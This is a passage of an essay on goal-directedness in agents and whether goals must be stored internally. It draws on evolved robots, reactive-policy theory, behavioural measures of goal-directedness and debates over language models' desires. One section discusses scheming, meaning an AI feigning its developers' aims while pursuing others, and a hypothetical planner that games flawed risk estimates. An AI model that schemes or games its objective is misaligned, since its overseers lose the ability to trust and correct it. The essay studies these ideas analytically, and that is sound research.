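The field explains both persistence and plasticity, the two marks that Lee and McShea measure. The bacterium is persistent because the gradient is still there to redirect it when it strays. It is plastic because the gradient covers a large area and can guide it from many starting points. The entity also needs enough freedom of movement to stray. In the lamp example, the light spreading over the dark area provides the guidance, and switching the lamp off removes it everywhere at once.

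One difficulty for McShea's account is that gravity guides Bedau's marble to the bottom of its bowl in much the same way. McShea holds that goal-directedness comes in degrees, so he can accept that the marble has some, but his account then covers many things that few people would say have a goal.

McShea also extends the account to human wants, where the field is inside the person. A want is a large-scale state that surrounds and guides smaller, quicker processes such as particular thoughts and movements. "External" therefore means external to whatever the field guides, which need not be the whole organism. For a traveller who intends to fly home on Sunday, the account relies on something lasting inside the traveller, though it need not be a representation. Rajcic and Søgaard also suggest treating goal-directedness as an emergent property of dynamic systems.

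### Agents that choose what they will sense

A reactive agent has no memory, but its movements change what it senses next. *Power and Limits of Reactive Agents* (Nolfi, 2002) describes several ways to exploit this. An agent can seek unambiguous views and avoid aliased ones, which look the same in different situations, or at least find positions from which those situations look less alike. It can also behave so consistently that its current view indirectly reveals something about the environment. Finally, useful behaviour can emerge from a long series of simple responses.

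In *Behavior and Cognition as a Complex Adaptive System*, Nolfi describes an experiment in which a small wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors had to find a cylinder in a walled arena of 60 by 35 centimetres and stay near it. At close range, walls and cylinders produced largely overlapping sensor readings, so it was hard to distinguish them using a single reading. Nolfi varied the controllers at random and kept the variants that spent the most time near the cylinder.

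The resulting robots roughly followed four rules. They turned left when the sensors on the right detected something, turned right when those on the left did, backed away from anything in front, and otherwise drove forward. According to the Laboratorio di Robotica Autonoma e Vita Artificiale, a network that connects the eight sensors directly to the two motors is enough to solve the task.

None of the four rules refers to cylinders, but near a cylinder, a left turn changes the robot's position so that its next response is a right turn, which leads to another left turn. The robot swings back and forth and stays where it is. Near a wall, one left turn leads to another until the robot faces open space and drives away. Staying near the cylinder is therefore an attractor of the robot and cylinder together. Nolfi notes that small changes in how sharply the robot turns can add up over time and destroy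 this attractor.

In *Is an Embodied System Ever Purely Reactive?* (2005), Eduardo Izquierdo-Torres and Ezequiel Di Paolo gave simulated agents two tasks that seem to require an internal state. The agents had to orient themselves to an object by sight, even when their sensory input was inverted, and to discriminate between objects. They succeeded at both with reactive controllers. Izquierdo-Torres and Di Paolo attribute this success to the agent's recent history of interaction with its environment, which leaves the agent in a position where a fixed response produces the right result.

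An agent with a fixed strategy can line itself up with an approaching object without ever finding out, or having to remember, whether its vision swaps left and right. Suppose the agent can sense how far away the object is. While the object is distant, the agent always moves left, far enough to ensure that the object is really on its right. Once the object is near, the agent moves right at a speed proportional to how far off-centre the object appears, whichever side it seems to be on. The agent therefore slows to a stop in line with the object whether or not its vision is inverted.

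Later simulations used controllers with no internal state to tell a wide hump from a narrow one. The agent moved along a line above both humps, sensed only the height directly beneath it, and had to stop on top of the correct one. The same height occurs on both humps, so the height reading alone could not identify the hump. The agents learned to arrive over each hump at about the same speed and then change speed as they crossed. Because height changes more quickly over a narrow hump, the agent reached the same height at a different speed on each hump, and the controller could respond to the combination of height and speed. All ten runs of each version of the task, stopping on the wide hump or on the narrow one, produced an effective agent.

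These controllers had no internal state, but they received the agent's speed as an input, so the agent's moving body carried information from one step to the next.

### When the cue has gone

In *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, Carvalho and Nolfi (2016) set a harder task than staying near a visible cylinder. A simulated robot drove down a corridor past two green markers, each on the left or the right. The markers indicated which way to turn at two later junctions, so there were four possible destinations. The robot had passed both markers before it had to act on either.

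Carvalho and Nolfi evolved three kinds of robot controller and tested the best of each in 600 trials. The simplest kind connected sensors directly to motors and had no memory, yet its best robot reached the correct destination in 71.7% of trials, compared with the 25% expected from choosing randomly among four. The best robot with internal neurons that changed gradually succeeded in 92.8% of trials, and the best robot that also had connections between those neurons succeeded in 96.3%.

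The memoryless robot kept the instruction in its position and heading. Two markers on the right drew it to the right-hand side of the corridor. A marker on the right followed by one on the left brought it back to the middle. It turned right at the first junction from both positions, but its starting position affected how it took the turn, and so which side of the next corridor it ended up on. That side determined its second turn. A separate network could predict the robot's final destination with 84% accuracy from its position and heading 40 centimetres before the first junction.

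The robots with internal neurons used the same strategy and carried it out more reliably. To test whether they remembered the instruction internally, Carvalho and Nolfi moved robots in mid-run to a position that normally led to a different destination. The memoryless robot and the one with unconnected internal neurons went to the destination that matched the new position in 98% of cases. The robot with connected neurons still reached its original destination in 60% of cases. This fell to 20% when the experimenters first held it in the new position for one second, and to zero when they held it there for three.

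All three robots behaved much alike in undisturbed runs, and an observer might have thought each one remembered where it was going. Only the displacement test distinguished a goal kept in bodily position alone from one that also had some internal support. That support was brief, so it helped the robot through small disturbances but would not have replaced position as the main way of storing the goal.

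In Carvalho and Nolfi's task, the use of position helped internal memory to develop, because a robot could add memory to a strategy that already worked. To test whether easy reactive strategies stop memory from evolving, they narrowed the corridors to 29 centimetres, which left a robot 17 centimetres wide little room to vary its position. Most of the best robots could then reach only one of the four destinations, and all three kinds of controller did significantly worse than in wide corridors.

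An agent can also benefit from marks it makes unintentionally. In one experiment in the artifact study by Martin and colleagues, the path formed during the run instead of being there from the start. They conclude that leaving a trail can reduce the capacity an agent needs to learn a good policy, even if it isn't trained to leave one. They also compared trails of differing quality and found that only some reduced the capacity needed.

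### An agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds

*The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) is the most thorough study of an agent of this sort. Objects fell from above, and the agent had to move sideways to catch the circles and avoid the diamonds. It detected them with seven distance sensors spread over 30 degrees. Its network had seven sensory neurons, five intermediate neurons and two motor neurons. Unlike Nolfi's robots, it had internal state, because each neuron took time to respond and so its activity partly reflected earlier input.

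Beer evolved the network's connections and response times but did not specify how it should solve the task. The best agent scored an average of 97.08% over 10,000 random trials. It first centred the object in its view and then scanned from side to side. If the object was a circle, the swings shrank until the agent was directly underneath, but if it was a diamond, the agent moved well clear.

The agent distinguished circles from diamonds mainly by width. The circles were 30 units wide and the diamonds about 42, and the agent treated objects of various shapes as diamonds once they were wider than about 33. Removing the corner that faced the agent made little difference, but a single corner on either side was enough to make the agent avoid the object.

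Beer then looked for the mechanism. For each position an object could occupy, the network had one or more resting states, each of which would move the agent sideways at a particular speed if the object stayed put. The neurons lagged behind the changing input, which Beer calls "neuronal inertia", so the agent overshot the centre and turned back several times. When he shortened the response times of the intermediate neurons, performance fell sharply. During the final scan, circles entered a region where the resting state would produce no sideways movement, and they stayed there. Diamonds had larger surrounding regions that pushed the agent away before it could settle.

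Beer used this analysis to make two predictions, and both were correct. The agent mistakenly caught certain objects even wider than the diamonds, and it avoided circles when one particular connection was briefly cut during the last scan.

Beer found no neuron that detected circles or corners, and no evidence that any combination of the intermediate neurons encoded width. The same neurons were active at several points in both kinds of trial. The network's responses also depended heavily on the situation. When Beer held an object still very close to the agent, the agent centred the diamond and moved away from the circle, the reverse of its normal behaviour. He concludes that the distinction between the shapes arises only when network, body and falling object interact, and that the network alone does not "know" the difference.

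He also swapped the object for one of the other shape partway through its fall. If the agent had formed an intention early and kept it, late swaps would have made no difference. Instead, the agent seemed committed to catching at some moments and uncommitted shortly afterwards, and became firmly committed only near the end.

Beer's results show that internal state can be essential to a task without encoding the features an observer would use to describe the task. They are less informative about goals, because the agent always had to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Evolution could build that goal into the fixed connections, so Beer had no reason to look for a changing state that represented it. A better test would use a signal at the start of each trial to indicate which shape the agent had to catch.

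### Absent goals and known mistakes

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in *Doing Without Representing?* (1994) that critics of representation had drawn their examples from tasks that were too easy. They called other tasks "representation-hungry". Some, such as planning next year's holiday, involve things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible. Others require an agent to respond to a property with no simple physical sign. Valuable objects, for example, need not look alike, feel alike or weigh the same, so no sensor can pick them out directly.

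The lamp that goes out is a simple case of absence. Many goals are harder cases because they concern something that does not yet exist, so the agent cannot sense it. A traveller cannot see or hear next Sunday's flight, for example. A calendar entry can stand in for the flight, but the traveller then still relies on a representation, though an external one.

Beer concedes that the objection is partly right, since the falling object is always in view. He replies that the object alone does not control the agent, because the same view can lead to different movements depending on the network's state. He also argues that any agent with internal state can carry out sequences without prompting and prepare for future events, and that few people would count every internal state as a representation. But these arguments do not show that an agent could pursue an absent goal using internal states that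 do not represent it.

Clark raises a different objection in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, a commentary on Beer's paper. Clark imagines a child playing the circles-and-diamonds task as a video game. The child may make a move, realise at once that it is wrong, and be unable to stop. Similarly, someone may read and understand a "Do Not Flush" sign on a broken toilet and flush it anyway. In such cases the person acts against their own goal. One possible explanation is that the person represents the goal of not flushing, but another process controls the hand.

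Beer's agent cannot make this kind of mistake because, although it can fail to catch a circle, it makes no separate judgement that the failure could contradict. Clark suspects that treating neural, bodily and environmental influences as interchangeable parts of one system hides an important difference between factors that affect action directly and factors that affect it through what an agent thinks or remembers. He allows that the second kind may lie outside the brain, and that people may represent a goal partly with their fingers or with pen and paper.

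Clark also questions the swapping experiment because it treats a decision as an irreversible commitment. People often make a firm decision and later change their minds, as Bratman's account also allows. However, Clark's examples concern people who can report their goals, so they don't show whether simpler agents need anything similar to persist.

### Whether selection favours representation

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, approached the question with a measure. They define the amount of representation in an agent as

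R = I(E : M | S)

where E is the state of the environment, M is the agent's internal state and S is what its sensors currently show. R is the information, in bits, that the internal state carries about the environment beyond what the sensors already provide. Suppose a block is equally likely to be large or small, and one internal unit always records which. If the sensors currently give no clue to the size, R is 1 bit. If they show it clearly, R is 0, even though the unit matches the block perfectly.

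Marstaller and colleagues evolved agents to catch small blocks and avoid large ones, as in Beer's task. But the blocks fell diagonally, and the agent's four sensors had a gap in the middle, so most sensor patterns did not reveal the block's size. Agents needed memory because they had to compare what they sensed at two or more moments. The researchers evolved 200 populations of artificial neural networks and 200 of "Markov brains", networks of small logic gates, for 10,000 generations each.

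On average, both performance and R increased. In 18 of the 200 runs, the Markov brains solved all 80 test cases, while the best neural network solved 77. The Markov brains' actions also came to depend less on the latest sensor readings. By the end, Markov brains with higher R tended to perform better (correlation 0.55). For the neural networks, the correlation was −0.10 and not statistically significant. Marstaller and colleagues speculate that the neural networks' more restricted computation made it harder for them to store information about the environment.

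These results support Clark and Toribio on one point, since agents that had to use past information did come to store it. But R measures correlation, so a record that the agent never used would also raise R. Nor can R detect a representation of the goal in this experiment, because the goal of catching small blocks never varied, and a quantity that never varies shares no information with anything. The information that grew over the generations was about the blocks.

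Jose Fernandez-Leon's *Evolving cognitive-behavioural dependencies in situated agents for behavioural robustness* (2011) compares two types of agent that evolved to approach one kind of object and avoid another. Without sensory input, a monostable agent's network always settles into the same resting state, while a bistable agent's network can settle into either of two, so in principle it can hold one bit of information about the past indefinitely. The monostable agents nevertheless tended to cope better when Fernandez-Leon disturbed their sensors and motors, mutated their parameters or altered their structure. He attributes this to their greater reliance on coupling with the environment.

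A likely reason is that a network with two resting states can get stuck in the wrong one, while a network with one resting state drifts back and lets the current input take over. Drifting back is an advantage only while the input remains informative. In the dark field, the monostable agent would eventually lose its instruction, while the bistable agent could keep it. Relying on position to keep a destination also has a weakness, as Carvalho and Nolfi's robots show. Displacing the robots changed the position in which they kept their destination, and only the robot with some internal memory could recover.

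## The view that goals are attributed from outside

Nolfi's robot stays beside a cylinder although none of its four rules refers to cylinders. Someone watching it could still predict much of what it does by supposing it wants to be near the cylinder. Some philosophers think being predictable in this way is enough to have a goal. For them, the goal lies in the pattern of behaviour, and it is real if attributing it makes the system easier to predict.

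### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett, the best-known defender of this view, distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, an observer applies the laws of physics to the system's material state. From the design stance, the observer assumes that the system will work as its designers intended, as people do when they set an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. Someone playing chess against a computer can predict its moves better this way than by studying its circuits.

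Dennett held that a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025). Philosophers call the general position interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) that, on this view, beliefs and desires need no particular internal correlate, only the right patterns in a system's overall behaviour.

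*AI Wellbeing* applies this view to a language-model agent that plans a Valentine's Day party. The agent has many conversations during the day, and little besides the goal of holding the party unifies them or explains why the party took shape. The agent keeps a "memory stream", a running record in ordinary sentences. A philosopher who identifies beliefs with stored representations would look for the relevant sentence in that record, while an interpretationist needs only the agent's behaviour.

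Suppose that three robots drive down the corridor, and each turns the way it was told nine times out of ten. One keeps the instruction circulating in its controller, one reads it off a display, and one stays close to the wall on the side where it has to turn. Assuming that the robot wants to take the indicated passage predicts its behavior equally well in all three cases, so on Dennett's view they all have that goal. Whether a stored state is required then depends on what explains each robot's behavior, and the answer differs from robot to robot, but it doesn't affect whether the goal is real.

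Dennett did not deny that such systems may contain representations. He thought people first find that the intentional stance works on something and then interpret some of its internal states as representations, because of the part those states play in regulating its behaviour. He also did not think goals were a matter of taste. An observer who predicted every movement of the three robots from physics alone, but never noticed that they head for the indicated passage, would have missed a real regularity. In control theory, there is a similar dispute over whether a controller contains a model of its surroundings or an observer merely interprets it as containing one.

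### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. Their measure compares how well two hypotheses predict an agent's actions: that the agent is pursuing a particular goal, and that it is choosing at random. For a known goal, the calculation has three steps:

1. Express the goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a score.
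2. For every level of success an agent could have, find the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond how well it does.
3. Take whichever of these policies best predicts the agent's actions, and subtract the accuracy of uniform guessing.

Accuracy here means the average logarithm of the probability that a policy assigns to the action the agent takes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

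Suppose that the corridor robot has two options and takes the one that fits its instruction 90% of the time. The best-predicting policy also gives that option a probability of 0.9, while guessing gives each option 0.5. The gain is

0.9·ln(0.9) + 0.1·ln(0.1) − ln(0.5) ≈ −0.325 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37 nats

A robot that turns correctly 80% of the time gives a gain of 0.19 nats, which is the figure MacDermott and colleagues give for a mouse that heads towards cheese four times out of five. A robot that always turned correctly would score 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that turned at random would score zero. Gains add up over repeated decisions. If the robot turns correctly at nine junctions out of ten, that exact sequence of turns is about 40 times as likely under the goal hypothesis as under random guessing.

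The result depends on which outcomes the observer considers. If half the instructions are "left" and half are "right", the robot goes left half the time, so the goal "be in the left-hand passage" scores zero. Only the goal "be in the passage that the instruction indicated" scores 0.37. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise including the instruction when measuring agents that receive their goals as input. The basic measure also gives 0.37 to a robot that turns the wrong way 90% of the time, because its behavior is also predictable with respect to the goal. They suggest putting a minus sign on that robot's score if the two cases need to be distinguished.

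In a small test, a simulated agent had to cross a windy grid to reach a target without going over a cliff. The score fell towards zero as the agent's choices became more random. It also fell when the target was larger, even though the agent still acted optimally, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that an agent is trying. But the score stayed high when it was calculated for whichever goal fitted best. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the target, so a narrower goal than the official one predicted its path better.

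The measure can't always distinguish a goal from a necessary step towards it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a later outcome only through some intermediate state, its decisions score at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. For example, if the robot can reach a charging point only by entering the left-hand passage, its decisions will score at least as high for entering the passage as for recharging.

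They also acknowledge that any agent whose actions are fully determined gets a maximum score for the "goal" of performing exactly those actions, so an observer has to exclude such trivial goals. Conversely, an observer who never considers the agent's real target may find no sign of a goal. They therefore recommend reading the score as evidence from the chosen variables, and a low score doesn't show that the agent lacks a goal.

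### Separating effort from ability

A low score on such a measure may also mean that an agent is trying and failing. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, controlled for this by comparing an agent's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance within its abilities − random performance)

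A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks, and random choices average 15 centimetres. A model that could average 17 but averages 16.5 scores 0.75. A less capable model that could average only 16, and does, scores 1, although its towers are shorter.

Everitt and colleagues estimated language models' abilities by testing them separately on the parts of each task. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading was noisy, so they had to repeat measurements to get an accurate height. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without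 taking more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

Some of the tests bear directly on persistence. In one, each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and the models sometimes received irrelevant extracts from Wikipedia. In another, a tower fell down at a preset height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. The models ranked in a broadly similar order on the four main tasks, and this order mostly matched their willingness to rebuild the tower. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model. The consistency is some evidence that observers don't merely project goals onto models, but every test involved stacking or measuring simulated blocks.

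The score also measures only how a model pursues the goal stated in the prompt. A model trained to finish quickly may take few measurements because it is pursuing that aim as well. The method does not show where a model keeps the goal, because the prompt specified it throughout and the researchers did not examine the models' internal activity.

### Rajcic and Søgaard's objections

Rajcic and Søgaard go further than Dennett and conclude that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, and a different model could give a different score.

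Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections to behavioural measures are technical. If there is no cheese in the maze, or if the mouse is replaced by a stone that cannot move, every behaviour does equally well. Since even random behaviour is then optimal, they argue that these measures count the agent as fully directed towards something it cannot affect. But MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives zero in these cases, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge in a note. Zero is sensible if the score measures evidence, since nothing the stone does could be evidence that it wants cheese.

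Their point about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, any food, or an end to its hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or save it for later. Any description of a goal can be made more specific by adding a condition, and the mouse's behaviour so far may fit both versions. Experimenters can rule out some candidates, for instance by swapping the cheese for another food, but they can never test every refinement.

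This shows that goals have no sharp boundaries, but it does not make all attributions equally good. If the mouse ignores cheese when it is full, the hypothesis that it always wants cheese is wrong, whoever is observing. A score can also be objective once an observer has chosen the candidate goal and the outcomes to measure, because anyone who makes the same choices will get 0.37 nats for the robot.

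Rajcic and Søgaard add that real agents respond to one another. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. Calculating the best strategies quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible decisions grows, and without those strategies an observer has nothing to compare the mice's behaviour with.

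Proponents of this view make two objections to looking for goals inside a system. The first is multiple realisability: different internal mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour, even within one system, so a method that recognises one mechanism may miss another. The second is that a system's surroundings partly determine what its goal is. A mouse may learn to search for cheese while aware only that it is looking for something yellow. An astronaut who sets out for the Evening Star is on the way to Venus, whether or not she knows it. Examining only the inside of the mouse or the astronaut would not reveal the full goal.

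The second objection is convincing about what a goal is directed at, but the mouse still needs some internal state that makes it respond to yellow things. If an experimenter signalled a different colour at the start of each run and then removed the signal, the mouse would also have to retain the colour somehow.

Rajcic and Søgaard recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations of interacting agents, where researchers could observe features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms without first deciding what an agent wants. They compare this to training pilots in a flight simulator. They accept that existing measures can be useful in suitable settings, and they note the objection to their proposal that people may come to use AI agents in ways today's simulations do not include.

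### Can anyone read a goal from raw weights?

To support their case against internal measures, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks easy enough to guarantee that training would succeed. They then tested whether a second classifier could identify each network's task from its raw weights. With enough networks for a reliable test, the classifier did no better than chance. A non-linear classifier also failed. They conclude that goals are "not directly encoded" in such networks.

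The result does not support such a broad conclusion. Anyone could try to sort the networks by testing each one on examples from both tasks to see which task it performs well. A network's answers depend only on the examples and its weights, so if the two groups behave differently, the difference must be in their weights. If they behave the same, one solution works for both tasks, and there were never two distinct goals.

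Separately trained networks can store the same solution in different ways. If a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, weights of 2 and 3 produce the same output as weights of 1 and 6, or −2 and −3. A hidden layer of ten units can also be arranged in any of 3,628,800 orders without changing what the network does. A classifier that receives the weights as a plain list has to learn that all these versions are equivalent.

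Different networks could encode the same goal in different ways, so failing to find a pattern shared across many networks does not show that none of them encodes a goal. To find out whether a particular network does, a researcher would do better to compare its activity under different goals, as researchers have done with a language-model agent. Each unit keeps its place in the network across these comparisons, and the researcher can change the activity to see whether the behaviour changes with it.

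Sorting data points is also a poor stand-in for pursuing a goal over time. The networks had a fixed task and no state to carry from one step to the next, so the experiment could not have detected a changing state that might preserve an instruction in the corridor. The experiment does support a narrower version of the point about multiple realisability. A detector that works on one set of networks may not work on others, even if they have learned the same thing.

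### Goal realism and goal reductionism

A related dispute concerns scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, considered the argument that training is likely to produce schemers because many more possible goals would lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply mainly that we can infer little about which outcome training will produce from the number of possible outcomes. They also criticise a view of goals that could make the argument seem stronger.

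Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope use **goal realism** for the view that an AI system's goals are more fundamental than its behaviour and explain it. In the simplest version, the system has a "goal slot" and a separate mechanism for achieving whatever the slot contains. They prefer **goal reductionism**, the view that a system learns many rules of thumb that different contexts activate, and that people may describe the resulting pattern as a goal. Belrose later explained that their argument against realism was a fallback for readers who still thought that counting possible goals was legitimate.

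One of their arguments is that training should favour specialised systems, because a system with a fully interchangeable goal has to learn information that might matter for some other goal and cannot take all the shortcuts that suit its present one. This is persuasive for an agent that always does the same thing, like Beer's circle-catcher. It is weaker for an agent that receives new instructions on every run, because that agent needs flexibility to do well in training.

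Another argument is that even an explicit inner objective may be a poor guide to behaviour. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planning system that asks a language model for several surgical plans, estimates each one's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If it considers enough plans, it may pick one that exploits a flaw in the estimates, such as a plan to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. Someone who described the system as wanting to avoid lawsuits would not have predicted this.

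The example counts against inferring a system's goal directly from a component labelled "objective", but it also gives a reason to examine how the system works internally. An engineer who knew how the system generated and scored plans might have expected the cleaning plan. An observer who had seen it choose among only a few sensible plans would have had no warning.

Belrose and Pope's third argument concerns how precise a goal can be. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots, which are usually the same thing in a frog's world. Fodor thought that natural selection could not settle the question, and treated this as a problem for the theory. Belrose and Pope answer that the frog has no perfectly precise goal to identify. A realist can agree, because the frog may still have a real internal state that responds to small dark moving things and triggers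 the snap, even if neither "fly" nor "dot" describes it exactly.

One critic of the essay thought the overall point of its attack on goal realism was probably mostly true of language models but false of humans, and found most of the arguments for it too confused to be much evidence about either. The critic also suggested that general-purpose search, which could work towards many different goals, might emerge because it is a compact substitute for many separate rules. If so, the pressures that help networks generalise could also produce something like a goal slot.

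There is also a middle position between the two views. A goal could have real internal causes that are spread across a network, with no single slot where one goal could be replaced by another. Belrose and Pope leave open which learned patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations and how these patterns will affect an agent's behaviour over long periods.

### What language models want

Interpretationists have applied their approach to chatbots. In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman ask which desires best explain a language model's behaviour. They treat each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, rather than looking for a single set that belongs to the whole model. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, takes a similar view but speaks of "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which lets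 him describe the behaviour without claiming that the desires are genuine. He ties each quasi-agent to the memory thread of a conversation.

If this is right, it narrows down where such goals could be kept. Many conversations run on the same fixed weights, so the weights alone can't explain why a model pursues a refund in one conversation and a proof in another. The difference has to come from the text of each conversation and the activity it produces in the model. Goldstein and Levinstein also look for internal representations, so for them good predictions alone would not settle whether a model has a goal.

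Desires inferred from behaviour can also be fragile. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, had language models divide money in simple games. Most models favoured equal splits, which suggests that they dislike inequality more than people usually do in such experiments. But the models moved towards maximising their own payoff when the researchers hid the social context of the game or used control vectors, which alter a model's internal activity. An observer who had seen only the original wording would have attributed to the models a preference that did not hold when the game was presented differently.

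### Whether the pattern will continue

The main difficulty for the attribution view is explaining why a goal that fits a system's past behaviour should also fit its behaviour in new circumstances. Participants in a discussion of the intentional stance on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, noted that arguments about the dangers of AI often depend on this. These arguments predict that a system will do something new once it is in use, because it will pursue its goal in circumstances it has never met. The intentional stance may have predicted the system's behaviour well so far, but that gives no reason to expect the same goal to fit in new circumstances unless something is producing the pattern and will go on producing it.

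The three corridor robots each score 0.37 nats while the corridor stays as it is, but no one could predict from those scores which robot would fail after a given change. If someone switches off the display, the robot that relied on it has to guess and its score falls to zero, while the other two perform as before. If someone instead moves all three to the middle of the corridor, the robot that relied on the wall fails.

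Defenders of the intentional stance reply that a good attribution should also predict what a system would do in situations no one has observed. Lederman and Mahowald also count such predictions among the benefits of attributing beliefs and desires. By this stricter standard, the robot that depends on the display never had quite the same goal-directed pattern as the one with an internal signal. But to know whether an attribution meets the standard, an observer has to test the system in new conditions or understand its mechanism. The defenders in the forum discussion keep the intentional stance as an account of what an agent is, but agree that predicting a particular AI system's behaviour in new conditions takes further assumptions about how it works and how training shaped it.

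Simulations like those Rajcic and Søgaard recommend can let researchers test more conditions, but they leave the same gap wherever real use differs from the simulation. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that knowing the algorithm a network has learned might reveal which outcomes it is directed towards, in a way that holds up when conditions change. In 2024, however, they considered behavioural methods more practical because the study of networks' internal mechanisms was still at an early stage.

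*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that identifying beliefs and desires from internal states alone is too fragile, and that researchers must ground such claims in behaviour. A signal that seems to mean "left" in one corridor may play a different role in another. To show that the signal keeps the robot on course, a researcher would have to change it in more than one corridor and watch which way the robot turns.

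## Which tasks force an agent to carry information forward

A robot can steer towards a lit lamp without memory, but it needs memory to act on an instruction it received earlier. Reinforcement-learning theory makes this difference precise by modelling a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so earlier events make no further difference to what comes next. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, with later rewards weighted less by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

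If an agent can observe the whole state and the rewards are fixed, at least one optimal policy is reactive. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), state this standard result for every finite MDP. The reason is visible in the equation for the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards:

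Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here R is the immediate reward, P is the probability of reaching the next state s′, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on how the agent reached s. An action that is best in s is therefore best whatever happened before, so the agent can follow a fixed table that gives one action for each state.

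Suppose a maze has one exit, which never moves, and the agent can always see which cell it is in. A table that gives a move for each cell can send the agent one step closer to the exit every time. If someone carries the agent to another part of the maze, it heads for the exit from there. The agent keeps pursuing its goal without any changing internal state, and the goal is built into the weights that encode the table. The same is true if the exit moves between runs but a sign always shows its location, because the sign is part of the observed state.

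The result guarantees only that a reactive optimal policy exists. Training might still produce an agent that keeps records it doesn't need.

### Situations that look the same

The guarantee fails under aliasing, when two situations call for different actions but look the same to the agent. Singh and colleagues show how much reward an agent can lose this way, using a task with two states that look identical and two actions, A and B. In one state, A earns a reward and moves the agent to the other state, where B earns a reward and moves it back. The wrong action brings a penalty as large as the reward for the right one and leaves the agent where it is.

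With rewards of +1 and −1 and γ = 0.9, the possible agents compare as follows:

| Agent | Total discounted reward |
|---|---|
| Can see which state it is in | 10 |
| Always takes the same action | −8 at best |
| Chooses at random each time | 0 on average |
| Alternates between A and B | 8 at worst |

An agent that repeats one action wins at most once and then loses at every step. Choosing at random is better, so the best reactive policy under aliasing may have to be random. Alternating between actions is better still, but the agent needs one bit of memory to store its last action. The gaps between these agents grow without limit as the rewards get larger.

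Michael Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best reactive policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Even the best reactive policy can perform very badly (Kaelbling, 1996). In Kaelbling's example of an agent trying to get to a printer, any deterministic policy without memory takes infinitely many steps on average. These are worst cases, however, and reactive policies do fairly well in many tasks with incomplete observations.

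Aliasing can also affect when an agent gives up. Suppose half of all stuck doors are locked, and the rest are stiff, with a one in two chance of opening on each push. After three failed pushes, the probability that the door is locked is 8/9, so a robot might sensibly try another route. But the door looks the same after every push, so a deterministic reactive robot that pushes once will push a locked door forever, and one that chooses at random will sometimes give up after a single try. To stop after exactly three failures, the robot needs four internal states, for zero, one, two and three failures. These states record its progress, and the goal of getting through the door can stay in the weights.

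### The corridor in numbers

In the corridor example, an arrow at the start points left or right with equal probability. Suppose that the robot then drives down the middle between identical walls, and that a wrong turn at the junction ends the run. A reactive robot sees the same junction every time, so it turns left with some fixed probability p. Its chance of success is

½·p + ½·(1 − p) = ½

whatever p is. One stored bit raises this to 100%. The robot sets the bit when it sees the arrow, leaves it unchanged in the corridor and reads it at the junction.

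The bit has to be reliable for the whole drive. If it has a 1% chance of flipping at each of 100 steps, it is correct at the junction only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess.

A reactive agent can do badly and still earn a misleadingly high score. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* uses a version of the task in which a correct turn earns 4 points and a wrong one loses 0.1, so guessing averages 1.95 points out of a possible 4. *Explain My Surprise* (2022) subtracts 3 points for a wrong turn, which lowers the average for guessing to 0.5.

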